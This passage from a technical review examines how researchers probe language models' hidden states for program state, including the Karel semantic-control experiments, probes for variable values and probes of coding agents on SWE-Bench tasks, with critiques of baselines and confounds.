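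To probe for those intermediate states, the researchers had the model write programs and recorded its hidden state at each instruction, averaged over the layers into 1,024 numbers. They ran the same programs to get three labels: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. A probe's score was the geometric mean of its accuracies on the three. For the current state, the linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3%. (They also probed for future states, to see whether the model plans ahead.)

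Much of the difference between the probes comes from the robot's direction. After the first instruction, the linear probe identified the direction 46.7% of the time, the one-layer probe 76.7% and the two-layer probe 89.1%. For position, the figures were 85.0%, 92.9% and 93.3%. Direction depends on the number of right turns minus the number of left turns, modulo 4, which is much like the lamp problem. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the nonlinear probes found a direction that the model stores in nonlinear form or counted the turns themselves.

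Two other findings are only weak evidence that the model, rather than the probe, works out the robot's state. First, the probes could predict the states after one to five instructions, even though every training program had at least six and the model had never seen the results of shorter ones. This makes it unlikely that the model was just recalling results from its training data, but the probe could still have worked out the states itself. Second, the probes' scores rose as the model got better at writing programs in the second half of training. This would fit a model that was learning to track the robot, but a better model may also keep a clearer record of the text for the probe to work from.

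Probe scores from early in training can be misleading. At one point the model wrote the same program for every task, nine `pickMarker` instructions in a row. Probes can score well on such uniform programs because there is little to learn.

### The same programs under different rules

The rival explanation is that the hidden states record only the inputs and the program's text, and the probe learns to interpret them. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis, and they tested it by changing what the instructions do.

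| Instruction | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | picks up a marker | picks up a marker | turns right |
| `putMarker` | puts down a marker | puts down a marker | turns left |
| `turnRight` | turns right | turns left | moves forward |
| `turnLeft` | turns left | turns right | turns right |
| `move` | moves forward | moves forward | turns left |

Suppose the robot faces north on open ground and the program is `turnRight`, `move`, `putMarker`. Under the original rules it ends one square to the east, facing east. Under the flip rules it ends one square to the west, facing west. Under the adversarial rules it moves one square north, then turns left twice and ends facing south.

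The researchers reran every program under the new rules, from the same starting grids, to get new labels. They then trained a new probe to predict those labels from the original hidden states. The language model did not change and was never given the new rules. If its hidden states are only a record of the text, a probe should learn the new rules about as well as the old ones. If they also contain the robot's true state, a probe should learn the original rules more easily.

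| Probe | Original (%) | Flip (%) | Drop | Adversarial (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 10.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 66.7 | 12.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 6.2 |

(Jin and Rinard calculated the drops before rounding.) All the drops count against the syntactic record hypothesis. The adversarial drops are also larger than the flip drops. This is expected if the hidden states contain the true state, because a probe can often get the flipped state just by mirroring the true one.

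But a second hidden layer halves the adversarial drop, from 12.4 to 6.2 points, because accuracy rises by 9.4 points under the adversarial rules and only 3.2 under the original ones. Nothing in the model's training required it to represent where the robot would be under rules that the researchers made up afterwards. Some of the 76.1% accuracy under the adversarial rules comes from guessing common values and from overlap with the true state, but the stronger probe is probably also computing more of the state itself. The drop is smaller still for the state two instructions back, where the two-layer probe scores 85.4% under the original rules and 83.1% under the adversarial ones.

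The drop can understate how much of the score is due to the model. Suppose the hidden states contain both the robot's true state and a perfect record of the text. A strong enough probe would score 100% under any rules, so the drop would be zero even though the model had tracked the robot correctly. Even a small drop shows that the hidden states suit the original rules better than the new ones, provided that the new rules are no harder to learn and that the text itself gives the original rules no advantage.

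The p-values reported with the drops come from a test of whether the drop grows as the model gets better at writing programs, over snapshots from the second half of one training run. For the two-layer probe, this trend is statistically significant for the flip drop of 1.7 points (p = 0.011) but not for the adversarial drop of 6.2 points (p = 0.169). Snapshots from the same run are not independent, so even a low p-value is weaker evidence than it looks.

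### A fairer change of rules

In a follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) identified two flaws in their own control. One is that there is more to keep track of under the adversarial rules, which could explain the drop. The two marker instructions turn the robot under those rules, but don't affect its position or direction under the original rules.

The other flaw is that the text included the grids after each run, which were produced under the original rules. Even if the hidden states only recorded the text, they would therefore contain information about where the robot ends up under those rules, which would help the original probe more than the new one. Another test in the first study suggests that this mattered. When the researchers replaced the final grids with empty ones and supplied the programs themselves, the flip drop for the state one instruction back shrank from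 1.9 to 0.3 points for the one-layer probe, and from 1.7 to 0.1 for the two-layer probe. Training had never included empty final grids, though, so the model's hidden states may have been unusual.

The ideal comparison would train a second language model under the new rules. Write acc(A, B) for the accuracy of a probe on rules B when the language model learned rules A. With M as the original rules and M′ as the new ones, the effect of the model's training on a probe for M is

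acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Training another model takes a lot of compute, but it is unnecessary if the new rules only rename the instructions. Models trained on M and M′ then face the same problem with the names exchanged, so acc(M′, M) should equal acc(M, M′), which requires only a new probe on the existing model. (Jin and Rinard prove a more general version, with inequalities in place of this equality.) The adversarial rules do not simply rename the instructions, because two of their instructions turn the robot right, two turn it left and none leaves it alone.

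The follow-up used a newly trained model of the same size and new rules in which `turnRight` turns left, `turnLeft` moves forward and `move` turns right. The marker instructions stayed the same. It also used randomly chosen programs instead of the model's own, with a copy of the starting grid in place of the final grid.

| States probed | Probe | Accuracy, original rules (%) | Drop under new rules |
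|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 instructions | One hidden layer | about 48 | about 12 |
| After 6 to 10 instructions | Two hidden layers | about 51 | about 15 |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 instructions | One hidden layer | about 52 | about 4 |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 instructions | Two hidden layers | about 58 | about 7 |

This time the drop is larger when the probe has an extra layer. A probe that ran the program entirely by itself would have scored equally well under both sets of rules, so this experiment gives stronger evidence than the first that nonlinear probes can find something the model has computed. The table also shows that a higher raw score can come with a smaller drop.

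The result depends on which new rules are chosen. When Jin and Rinard exchanged only `move` and `turnLeft`, the drops were nearly the same as in the table. When they exchanged only left and right turns, as in the earlier flip test, the drops were around zero. They explain that this exchange usually just mirrors the robot's path, so the two sets of labels are very similar. They argue that a clear drop under one valid change of rules is enough to show that the model contributed, and that a zero under another is not evidence against it. That is reasonable, but anyone who tries many sets of rules should allow for the chance that one produces a drop by luck.

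Researchers appear to have made little use of this control on probes since then. Some have changed a language's rules to test a model's answers rather than a probe. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) puts formal rules in the prompt, changes the rules but not the program, and checks whether the model follows them. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) makes similar changes when asking a model whether a program will run.

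One obstacle is that ordinary programming languages are less symmetrical than Karel. A researcher could rerun the buggy `mean` function with plus and minus swapped, and `n` would then be 4 instead of 2 after line 3. But programmers use addition and subtraction differently, so swapping them does more than rename them, and the new values may be easier or harder to predict than the originals. The problem is worse for properties such as "passes its tests", because most working code would fail under the new rules.

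### When a nonlinear probe is justified

If the aim is only to predict whether an agent's code works, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe does the calculation. The useful comparison is with a classifier that reads the text directly, since this shows whether the hidden states improve the prediction.

A probe that predicts a value accurately doesn't show that the model computed it, because the probe may have done the computation itself. A linear probe is the natural first choice, and *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, uses one so that the probe adds no nonlinear computation of its own. But even a linear probe can run very simple programs. If the hidden state records how often `x += 1` and `x -= 1` have appeared, the probe can subtract one count from the other to get the net change in `x`.

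Linear probes are also better at showing where in a network information changes form. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) found that in forecasting models, nonlinear probes for properties such as volatility reached their best performance at the embedding layer, before any further processing. Linear probes improved later in the network, after an MLP had put the information into a form that was easier to decode linearly.

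A linear probe can still miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, although it is unclear how often this happens in language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a variable nonlinearly and uses it in that form. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do have clearly nonlinear representations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite strong evidence that neural networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, but a network can encode a concept without using it.

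The choice of label misled researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello. They first thought the model stored the board nonlinearly, because linear probes did badly at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked well if the label was "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move. Converting between the two kinds of label requires knowing whose turn it is, which is the same problem as in the lamp example. When a linear probe fails, a different label is therefore worth trying before a more powerful probe.

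If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, Barez and colleagues advise checking the result carefully, including against probes trained on random representations. They also suggest measuring description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a more complicated probe lowers it only if it saves more bits on the labels than its description adds.

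Researchers still need to limit a probe's complexity when they test it by changing the model's hidden states and watching its output. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task. The match scored perfectly on this kind of test, even though the models could not do the task.

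For Python, where renaming the instructions is rarely possible, the most practical control may be to train the same nonlinear probe on an untrained copy of the model. The copy receives the same text, so a high score there shows that the probe can compute much of the program state itself. A low score is less informative, because the untrained copy's activations may encode the text in a form that is harder for the probe to read, as Li and colleagues' results with GPT-2 suggest.

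## Reading the values of variables

A probe for whether `mean` passes its tests only has to separate two groups of hidden states, while a probe for the value of `n` has to tell many numbers apart and distinguish `n` from `total`. The researcher therefore has more choices to make, and a bad choice can cause the probe to miss a value that the model represents or score highly on one that it doesn't.

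### One probe for each variable, layer and token

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave language models short problems such as `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?`, in which every value is a single digit. They trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each token position and layer. Each probe computes ten scores from the hidden state h and predicts the digit with the highest score:

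score(c) = w_c · h + b_c, for c = 0, 1, …, 9

Problems of the same kind follow a fixed template, so the tenth token plays the same role in all of them. Token positions don't correspond this way across ordinary programs, so researchers have to choose a landmark to probe at, such as the end of a line or the last mention of a variable.

The number of probes grows quickly. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of text. For a task with seven inputs, the study needed 896 probes, one for each combination of 16 positions, four depths and 14 quantities.

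With so many probes, luck can affect claims about the layer where a value first appears, as well as the best score. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran short Python programs with single-digit answers through 16 models. For each program, they found the first layer where a linear probe gave the right digit, and the first where the model's own remaining layers could also produce the digit from that hidden state without seeing the code. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the second point came an average of 10.7 layers after the first. But a probe that guessed among ten digits independently at each of 28 layers would be right at least once 95% of the time, which would make the first point look too early. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the probe an eleventh answer, "none of the digits". Their main findings also held when they required two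 or three correct layers in a row.

### A class or a number

The alternative to ten classes is regression, which predicts the number itself as w·h + b and rounds it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, compared the two on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They gave it additions such as 327+471, took the hidden state at the equals sign and predicted the first digit of the answer. Regression did badly at every layer. On the same hidden states, a ten-class linear probe reached about 92% in the last few layers, as did a small MLP. So did a "circular" probe, which projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle:

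ŷ = (10 / 2π) · atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h)

The likely reason is that the model arranges digits in a circle, a pattern that Sun and colleagues saw in its deeper layers. If the ten digits are evenly spaced around the circle, the best weighted sum gives 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and about 1.9 for both 1 and 3. After rounding, it is right for at most two of the ten digits. A ten-class probe, which has a separate weight vector for each digit, gets all ten right. The weighted sum still explains 63% of the variance in the digits, so a regression can have fairly low error while identifying almost no values.

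*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) similarly found that a probe built on sine waves consistently beat linear regression on the vectors that models assign to number tokens.

A class probe can only predict values that appear in its training data, and it treats 2 and 7 as equally far from 8. This works for single digits, but a variable in a real program might hold 4,317 or −0.02.

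### Values that the prompt already contains

Random guessing among ten digits is right 10% of the time. But code often states its values outright, so a probe that picks one of the numbers written in the prompt will beat 10% without identifying which variable holds which number.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) ran solutions to standard Python exercises, recorded the final value of a variable and probed four code models for it. The probes' accuracy was 2.8 to 3.7 times the 10% baseline, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times the accuracy of choosing at random among the values in the prompt, which is about 31%. The study concentrates on cases where the model's own answer is wrong, which makes it a demanding test.

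The same confound appeared when a text described objects in boxes and then moved them around. Probes recovered an object's initial location with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but its current location with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29. Probes may have similar trouble with reassigned variables. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested pairings of names and values that a later instruction overwrote. On the cases that Pythia-1.4B got wrong, probe accuracy was 0.307, close to the baseline of choosing among the values in the prompt.

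Probes did much better in a test where the prompt did not contain the value to be found. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested six models that had to follow a variable through a Python program. They report probe accuracy of 5.8 to 9.3 times the stricter baseline, again measured on the models' errors. But the probes never beat the models' own output scores, which often ranked the right value second.

### A model that solves the task without a full table

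A low probe score is also hard to interpret, even when the model clearly can work out the values. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch on programs like this one, but 17 lines long:

```
b = 8
q = b
k = 2
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `z`, which the model can find by following the chain from `z` to `q` to `b` to 8. Chains had up to four steps, and the programs also contained other chains as distractors. The trained model answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

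Wu and colleagues then tested whether the model tracks the values of all the variables as it processes a program. They took the hidden state at the newline after each line and trained one linear probe per layer to predict a digit or "unassigned" for each of the 26 letters. The probe on the best layer, the sixth of 12, predicted the right value for 30.87% of assigned variables and the complete state for 8.90% of lines.

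Even these scores may overstate how well the probe works. After the first line, the complete state is a single variable whose value was just assigned. A probe that got every first line right and every later line wrong would score 6.25% on complete states. The 30.87% also has no baseline for guessing from the numbers in the program, and such guesses can score well. Partway through training, the model reached 56% accuracy mainly by answering with the number on line 1 or line 2, which works because long chains tend to start there.

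Activation patching gave a very different result. This method copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Here, the copied state came from a run on the same program with a different number at the start of the chain, such as `b = 3`. If copying one hidden state into the original run makes the model answer 3 instead of 8, that state carried the number.

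The number usually followed the chain. It appeared at the tokens to the right of the equals signs (`8`, `b` and `q`) in layers 6 to 9, then at the `z` in the last line, and finally at the colon, where the model gives its answer. When the answer was on line 1, the model often used a shortcut and moved the number to the colon almost immediately. At the right-hand tokens, Wu and colleagues also found one small set of directions for numbers and another for variable names. Swapping only those directions between two runs had the intended effect 92.17% of the time for numbers and 87.08% for names.

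Wu and colleagues conclude that the model routes the binding it needs from token to token and does not store the complete program state in any single vector. The evidence supports this for the newline tokens. But the probes and the successful patches used different tokens, so the two results don't conflict. The researchers found the directions for numbers and names by training linear classifiers at the right-hand tokens. The model may still store something like a table, with each line's entry at that line, which a probe at the newline would miss. A nonlinear probe might also find more at the newline than a linear one did.

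Negative patching results have the same weakness. In programs with four-step chains, patching failed to locate the number after the second step, although the model still answered correctly.

A model's task also affects what it stores. This model only had to answer a question about one variable, at the end, whereas the Karel model wrote programs in which every instruction acted on the same robot.

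Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a similar pattern in pretrained models, using the same kind of box problem as Ravulapalli and Chadha. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being moved in and out, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". At that last token, probes on CodeLlama-13B's hidden state predicted whether an object was in Box 1 with an accuracy near 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. Probes that predicted which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12, so the same hidden state mostly lacked information about the other boxes.

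Tang and colleagues suggest that the models have little need to update a running record because the objects' names stay in the text, where the models can look them up later. If that is right, the best place to probe for a variable's value is often the line that assigns it or a later token where the model needs it. A low score at the end of some other line is weak evidence that the model can't retrieve the value.

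### When a value becomes readable

Kudo and colleagues tested probes at every token position to study when a model works out each variable's value. Their models wrote intermediate steps in text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. For each variable, the researchers found the first token where the best layer's probe was more than 90% accurate.

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024) concluded that models solve one-step problems before the chain of thought begins. A later version of the study, published at the computational linguistics conference EACL 2026, concludes instead that models compute the values in these problems while writing the chain of thought. The table gives the best probe accuracy at any layer and token before the chain of thought, for Qwen2.5-7B in both versions.

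| Problem | Variable | Earlier version (%) | 2026 version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A = 1 + B, B = 2` | B | 100 | 100 |
| `A = 1 + B, B = 2` | A | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3` | B | 99.7 | 50.5 |
| `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3` | A | 54.7 | 17.9 |
| `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5` | C | 99.1 | 43.7 |

The likely cause is a stricter split between training and test problems, which serves much the same purpose as splitting by task. The earlier version only made sure that no complete problem appeared twice. The 2026 version also kept expressions apart, so an expression such as `2 + 3` could not appear in both training and test problems. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit answer, so with 10,000 training problems, each expression would appear about 90 times. A probe could learn to label hidden states containing `2 + 3` as 5, even if the model had not done the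 addition.

The interpretation of the unneeded variable C depended on this. In the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues took the 99.1% result for C as a sign that models compute every variable by brute force and then ignore the unneeded ones. In the 2026 version, they suggest that the model may skip unneeded values.

A strict split does not rule out every shortcut. If the hidden state encodes the two numbers a and b linearly, a ten-class linear probe can add them itself by giving each digit c the score 2c(a + b) − c², which is highest when c equals a + b. Such a probe would also work on new expressions, so a high score under the strict split would not prove that the model had added the numbers. Sun and colleagues checked for this in their three-digit additions. By layer 5, MLP probes could read the digits of both inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the answer did well only in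 much deeper layers. A probe that did all the addition itself should have succeeded earlier, unless the later layers put the inputs into a form that was easier to add.

Before the chain of thought, the score of 17.9% for A may reflect no more than guessing, since five of the nine models tested have the same score, 17.8%, which is probably how often the most common digit occurs. The 50.5% for B is well above that level, so the hidden states may contain part of the answer. The stricter split also leaves the probe fewer expressions to learn from, which could lower its score.

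During the chain of thought, the probes reached 100% for B and 97.4% for A, even with the strict split. Both values became readable shortly before the model wrote them. By then a high score is almost guaranteed, because the model is about to produce that digit and nearly always gets it right.

The patching results from both versions fit the idea that hidden states in the problem statement affect the answer mainly through the steps the model goes on to write. In the earlier version, replacing the hidden states where B had seemed readable changed the final answer every time the model was free to write new steps, but never when the researchers made it follow its original chain of thought. In the 2026 version, they kept the written steps fixed throughout, and replacing hidden states in the problem statement had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B's answer.

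### Regression from the last mention of a variable

In *CODERL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a value probe to study the effects of a training method. Reinforcement learning for code usually rewards a model when its program passes the tests. CodeRL+ also trains the model to predict the final values of the variables in its own failed programs. The researchers compared the resulting model with the original, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and with one trained by GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

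The probing procedure had four steps:

1. Divide each problem in HumanEval into sub-tasks with one input-output example each, and put 80% of each problem's sub-tasks in the training set and 20% in the test set.
2. Have the model write a program for each sub-task, run it on the example and record the final value of every numerical variable.
3. Feed the program back into the model and take the hidden state at the last mention of each variable.
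4. Rescale the values to run from −1 to 1 within each problem, and fit a linear regression for each layer.

The CodeRL+ model had a lower mean squared error than the other two at every layer, most clearly in the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that its hidden states better reflect what the code does when it runs.

That conclusion is doubtful because the split puts sub-tasks of the same problem on both sides. A model will often write nearly the same program for two of them, so a probe can learn to recognize `n` in the program for `mean` and predict its average value. Step 3 describes feeding in only the program. If the model did not also receive the example, its hidden states could not reveal how a value depends on the input, and no probe could do better than predicting the average.

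Rescaling can make such a guess look accurate. Suppose a corrected `mean` has three training inputs, for which `total` is 12, 30 and 90 and `n` is 3, 2 and 4. Rescaling maps the smallest value, 2, to −1 and the largest, 90, to 1. On a test input with seven numbers, a probe that always predicts the average training `n` of 3 is off by 4, but the rescaled error is only 0.09, and its square is 0.008. One large value in a problem can push all the others close to −1, and then almost any low guess scores well.

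The two choices also depend on each other. Jiang and colleagues calculated the scale from training data only, which is normally sensible. But every problem then needs examples in the training set, so the same procedure could not test the probe on a problem it wasn't trained on.

The last mention of a variable can also come before the text that determines its final value. Suppose a loop that runs while `n > 1` contains `steps += 1`, then `n = n // 2`, and the program never mentions `steps` again. If `n` starts at 8, the loop runs three times, but it would run seven times if the second line were `n = n - 1`. The hidden state at `steps` is the same in both programs, because the model has not yet reached the line that differs.

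All three models went through the same procedure, so these shortcuts were available for each and do not by themselves explain why one did better. But each model was probed on programs it had written, and the CodeRL+ model may have written code whose variables change less from one input to another. That would lower the error without any change in what its hidden states represent. The paper describes no control task, shuffled labels or comparison with a constant guess.

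The models' predictions of what a given program will output are better evidence that the training worked. The CodeRL+ model was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the GRPO model and 60.8% for the original. To find out whether the CodeRL+ model's hidden states also hold more accurate values, researchers could give all three models the same programs and inputs, test the probes on new problems, and compare the probes' errors with those from predicting each variable's average.

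## Program properties read from a coding agent at work

In the short programs used to study variables, a researcher can record every value. A coding agent repairing a real project handles thousands of lines of code, and the people running it mostly want to know whether the project works yet. In a July 2026 study, Silva and colleagues therefore probed for four properties of the whole program while the agents were still changing it.

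The two models are nearly the same size. Laguna-XS.2 has 33 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token, according to Poolside's *Laguna M.1 XS.2 technical report*. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion, also with 3 billion active. Both ran inside mini-swe-agent, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the output. Each attempt was limited to 100 steps, and the median attempt was about 36,000 tokens long.

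The 1,231 tasks came from SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. People checked that each task description in SWE-Bench-Verified contains enough information to solve the problem. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes SWE-Bench-Pro as harder and more varied.

### How an edit gets its labels

Both benchmarks come from fixes that a project's developers made. *StatePortal* (2026) defines the two kinds of test that such benchmarks use. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and passes after the developers' fix. A pass-to-pass test passes before and after the fix, so it catches a patch that breaks something else.

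Suppose the buggy `mean` function, which divides by `len(xs) - 1`, has three tests. `mean([2, 4, 6]) == 4` and `mean([5]) == 5` fail at the start. The third, `mean([]) == 0`, passes by luck, because the function divides 0 by −1. An agent then works on the function for 20 steps:

| Steps | Latest change | Parses | Passes all tests | Fails fewer tests than at the start | Breaks a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
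| 1–8 | none | yes | no | no | no |
| 9–14 | deletes `- 1` | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 15 | adds a check for an empty list but forgets a colon | no | no | no | yes |
| 16–20 | adds the colon | yes | yes | yes | no |

Deleting `- 1` makes the first two tests pass but causes the function to divide by zero on an empty list. Every hidden state recorded in steps 9 to 14 gets the labels in that row.

Any version of the code that passes all its tests also fails fewer tests than the starting code did. The labels for full and partial success therefore overlap heavily, and similar scores on the two are not independent evidence. The labels are also only as reliable as the tests. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the paper that introduced the harder benchmark, a correct solution may fail the original tests.

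### Scores by property, model and layer

Silva and colleagues trained 80 probes, one logistic regression for each combination of property, layer, model and benchmark. For each probe, they tried 20 random training configurations and kept the one with the best validation AUC. The table gives the AUC on unseen tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Property | Layer 1 | Layer 11 | Layer 21 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 |
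|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Laguna | parses | 0.502 | 0.560 | 0.566 | 0.571 | 0.548 |
| | passes all tests | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.705 | 0.649 |
| | fails fewer tests | 0.615 | 0.682 | 0.708 | 0.680 | 0.641 |
| | breaks a passing test | 0.548 | 0.645 | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.603 |
| Verified, Qwen | parses | 0.499 | 0.576 | 0.553 | 0.587 | 0.584 |
| | passes all tests | 0.648 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.828 | 0.751 |
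| | fails fewer tests | 0.646 | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.739 |
| | breaks a passing test | 0.533 | 0.594 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.681 |
| Pro, Laguna | parses | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.741 | 0.754 | 0.759 |
| | passes all tests | 0.587 | 0.692 | 0.732 | 0.712 | 0.673 |
| | fails fewer tests | 0.655 | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.700 | 0.665 |
| | breaks a passing test | 0.682 | 0.736 | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.725 |
| Pro, Qwen | parses | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.715 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
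| | passes all tests | 0.664 | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.777 |
| | fails fewer tests | 0.740 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.831 | 0.792 |
| | breaks a passing test | 0.713 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.732 |

For every property except parsing, the scores are lowest at layer 1, highest in the middle layers and somewhat lower at layer 40. Silva and colleagues suggest that the last layers replace abstract information with what the model needs to predict the next token. The gain from layer 1 to the middle layers is good evidence that the probes for passing all tests use more than the identity of the current token, but it doesn't show what else they use.

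On both benchmarks, the probes for passing all tests score about 0.10 higher on Qwen than on Laguna. Silva and colleagues conclude that Qwen encodes program properties more strongly. That may be right, but the scores are pooled, and a difference in how often the two agents succeed could also produce such a gap, as a calculation below shows.

### Why the parsing probes nearly fail on one benchmark

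On SWE-Bench-Verified, the parsing probes barely beat guessing. Silva and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of failures, since nearly every version the agents wrote was valid Python. With so few broken programs, a probe has little to learn from in training and its AUC is a noisy estimate, though a rare class does not lower AUC by itself.

Some other measures, such as the Brier score, would have hidden the problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If 99% of versions parse, a probe that always predicts 0.99 scores about 0.01, which looks excellent.

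The parsing probes do much better on SWE-Bench-Pro, but their scores barely rise after layer 1. Laguna's probe reaches 0.760 at layer 1 and never exceeds 0.779, and Qwen's goes from 0.727 to 0.737. Layer 1 has had only one round of attention, so the probes there probably rely on surface features of the text. They may be detecting the programming language. The benchmark includes both Go and Python, and the Go compiler rejects a program with an unused variable, while Python accepts one. If versions in some languages fail more often, a probe could score well by recognizing the language. Computing the AUC within each language would test this.

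### What shuffled labels and transfer rule out

In one of two checks on their probes, Silva and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, which scored between 0.500 and 0.507. This rules out memorized training examples as the source of the scores of probes trained on the true labels, but it does not rule out a confound.

The other check was to train a probe on one benchmark and test it on the other without retraining. The table gives the best layer in each case.

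| Property | Model | Verified only | Pro to Verified | Pro only | Verified to Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | Laguna | 0.571 | 0.553 | 0.779 | 0.532 |
| | Qwen | 0.587 | 0.531 | 0.737 | 0.564 |
| Passes all tests | Laguna | 0.727 | 0.669 | 0.732 | 0.645 |
| | Qwen | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.767 |
| Fails fewer tests | Laguna | 0.708 | 0.615 | 0.722 | 0.648 |
| | Qwen | 0.808 | 0.771 | 0.841 | 0.776 |
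| Breaks a passing test | Laguna | 0.678 | 0.620 | 0.745 | 0.626 |
| | Qwen | 0.721 | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.750 |

The parsing probes drop almost to chance. This could be because the probes trained on SWE-Bench-Pro learned to recognize languages, or because SWE-Bench-Verified lacks broken programs. The other probes keep most of their lead over guessing, though not at every layer. Laguna's probe for broken tests, trained on SWE-Bench-Verified, scores 0.500 or less on SWE-Bench-Pro at layers 1 and 11.

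Transfer between benchmarks rules out explanations specific to one benchmark, such as its project names or the style of its task descriptions. Silva and colleagues take it as confirmation that the probes "extract real signal related to program properties". But the same two models produced both sets of runs using the same mini-swe-agent program, and agents on both benchmarks tend to read files first, then edit, then test. A probe that picked up a nuisance signal from this routine would transfer just as well as one that detected properties of the program.

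The design does not rule out at least two such signals. Both are inferences from how the labels work, not findings of the study. The study's appendix gives run lengths, label rates and scores for each layer, but no control for either signal.

### Progress through the run

Before the agent's first edit, the program always fails, because benchmarks of this kind include only tasks where it does. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), for example, describes a benchmark that excludes any task without at least one fail-to-pass test. The labels "fails fewer tests" and "breaks a passing test" are also always "no" at this stage, because the code has not changed. A probe can therefore classify many negative examples correctly by recognizing that the agent is still reading files.

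A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let f be the share of hidden states recorded before the first edit and p the share of the later ones at which the code passes. A predictor that knows only whether an edit has happened ranks every passing state above every state from before the first edit, and ties with the failing states that come later. Its AUC is

AUC = [ f + ½(1 − f)(1 − p) ] / [ f + (1 − f)(1 − p) ]

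With f = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the AUC is 0.79. The predictor has learned nothing about whether any edit works, yet it would score higher than all of Laguna's probes for passing tests. With f unchanged, the AUC is 0.74 if p is 0.3 and 0.84 if p is 0.7. So a gap of 0.10 between two models could arise because one agent's edits succeed more often, even if both models encode the program equally well.

These values of f and p are illustrative, but a long stretch before the first edit is realistic. Srinivasan and colleagues examined runs of a different agent. Of the runs still going after 20,000 tokens, about two-thirds had not yet edited any code.

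The control is a baseline given only measures of how far the run has progressed, namely the step number and the number of tokens and edits so far. Mehta and Datta (2026) used a simple version of it for another question in *Plans Fade Fast*. They had Llama-3.1-70B play a text game about household chores and write down a plan early on. Then they replayed each game without the exchange that contained the plan, and measured how far the model's hidden states moved. This shift shrinks as the game goes on, so a probe could predict it just by detecting how many actions had passed.

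On unseen tasks, a regression on the step number and its square explained 57.5% of the variance in the difference, and a linear probe on the hidden state explained 84.7%. After Mehta and Datta removed what the step number predicted, the probe still explained 56.6% of the remaining variance. They chose the layer using all 80 tasks, so the probe's figures are probably a little too high. A probe's good score can come mostly from the step number, as it does here, and still partly reflect other information in the hidden state.

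The outcome is harder to predict for program properties. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final result of Laguna's runs in the same collection, a baseline that used only each run's length so far had a higher pooled AUC than their hidden-state probe at all four early checkpoints. But they assigned one label to each whole run, whereas Silva and colleagues' labels change with each edit.

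A more direct control leaves out hidden states from before the first edit and compares the rest only with states that follow the same number of edits. In the example with `mean`, the probe would have to rank states from steps 9 to 14 against states that follow the first edit in other attempts. Within-task AUC alone would not be enough, because the same task can include hidden states from before and after an edit.

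### Test results already in the conversation

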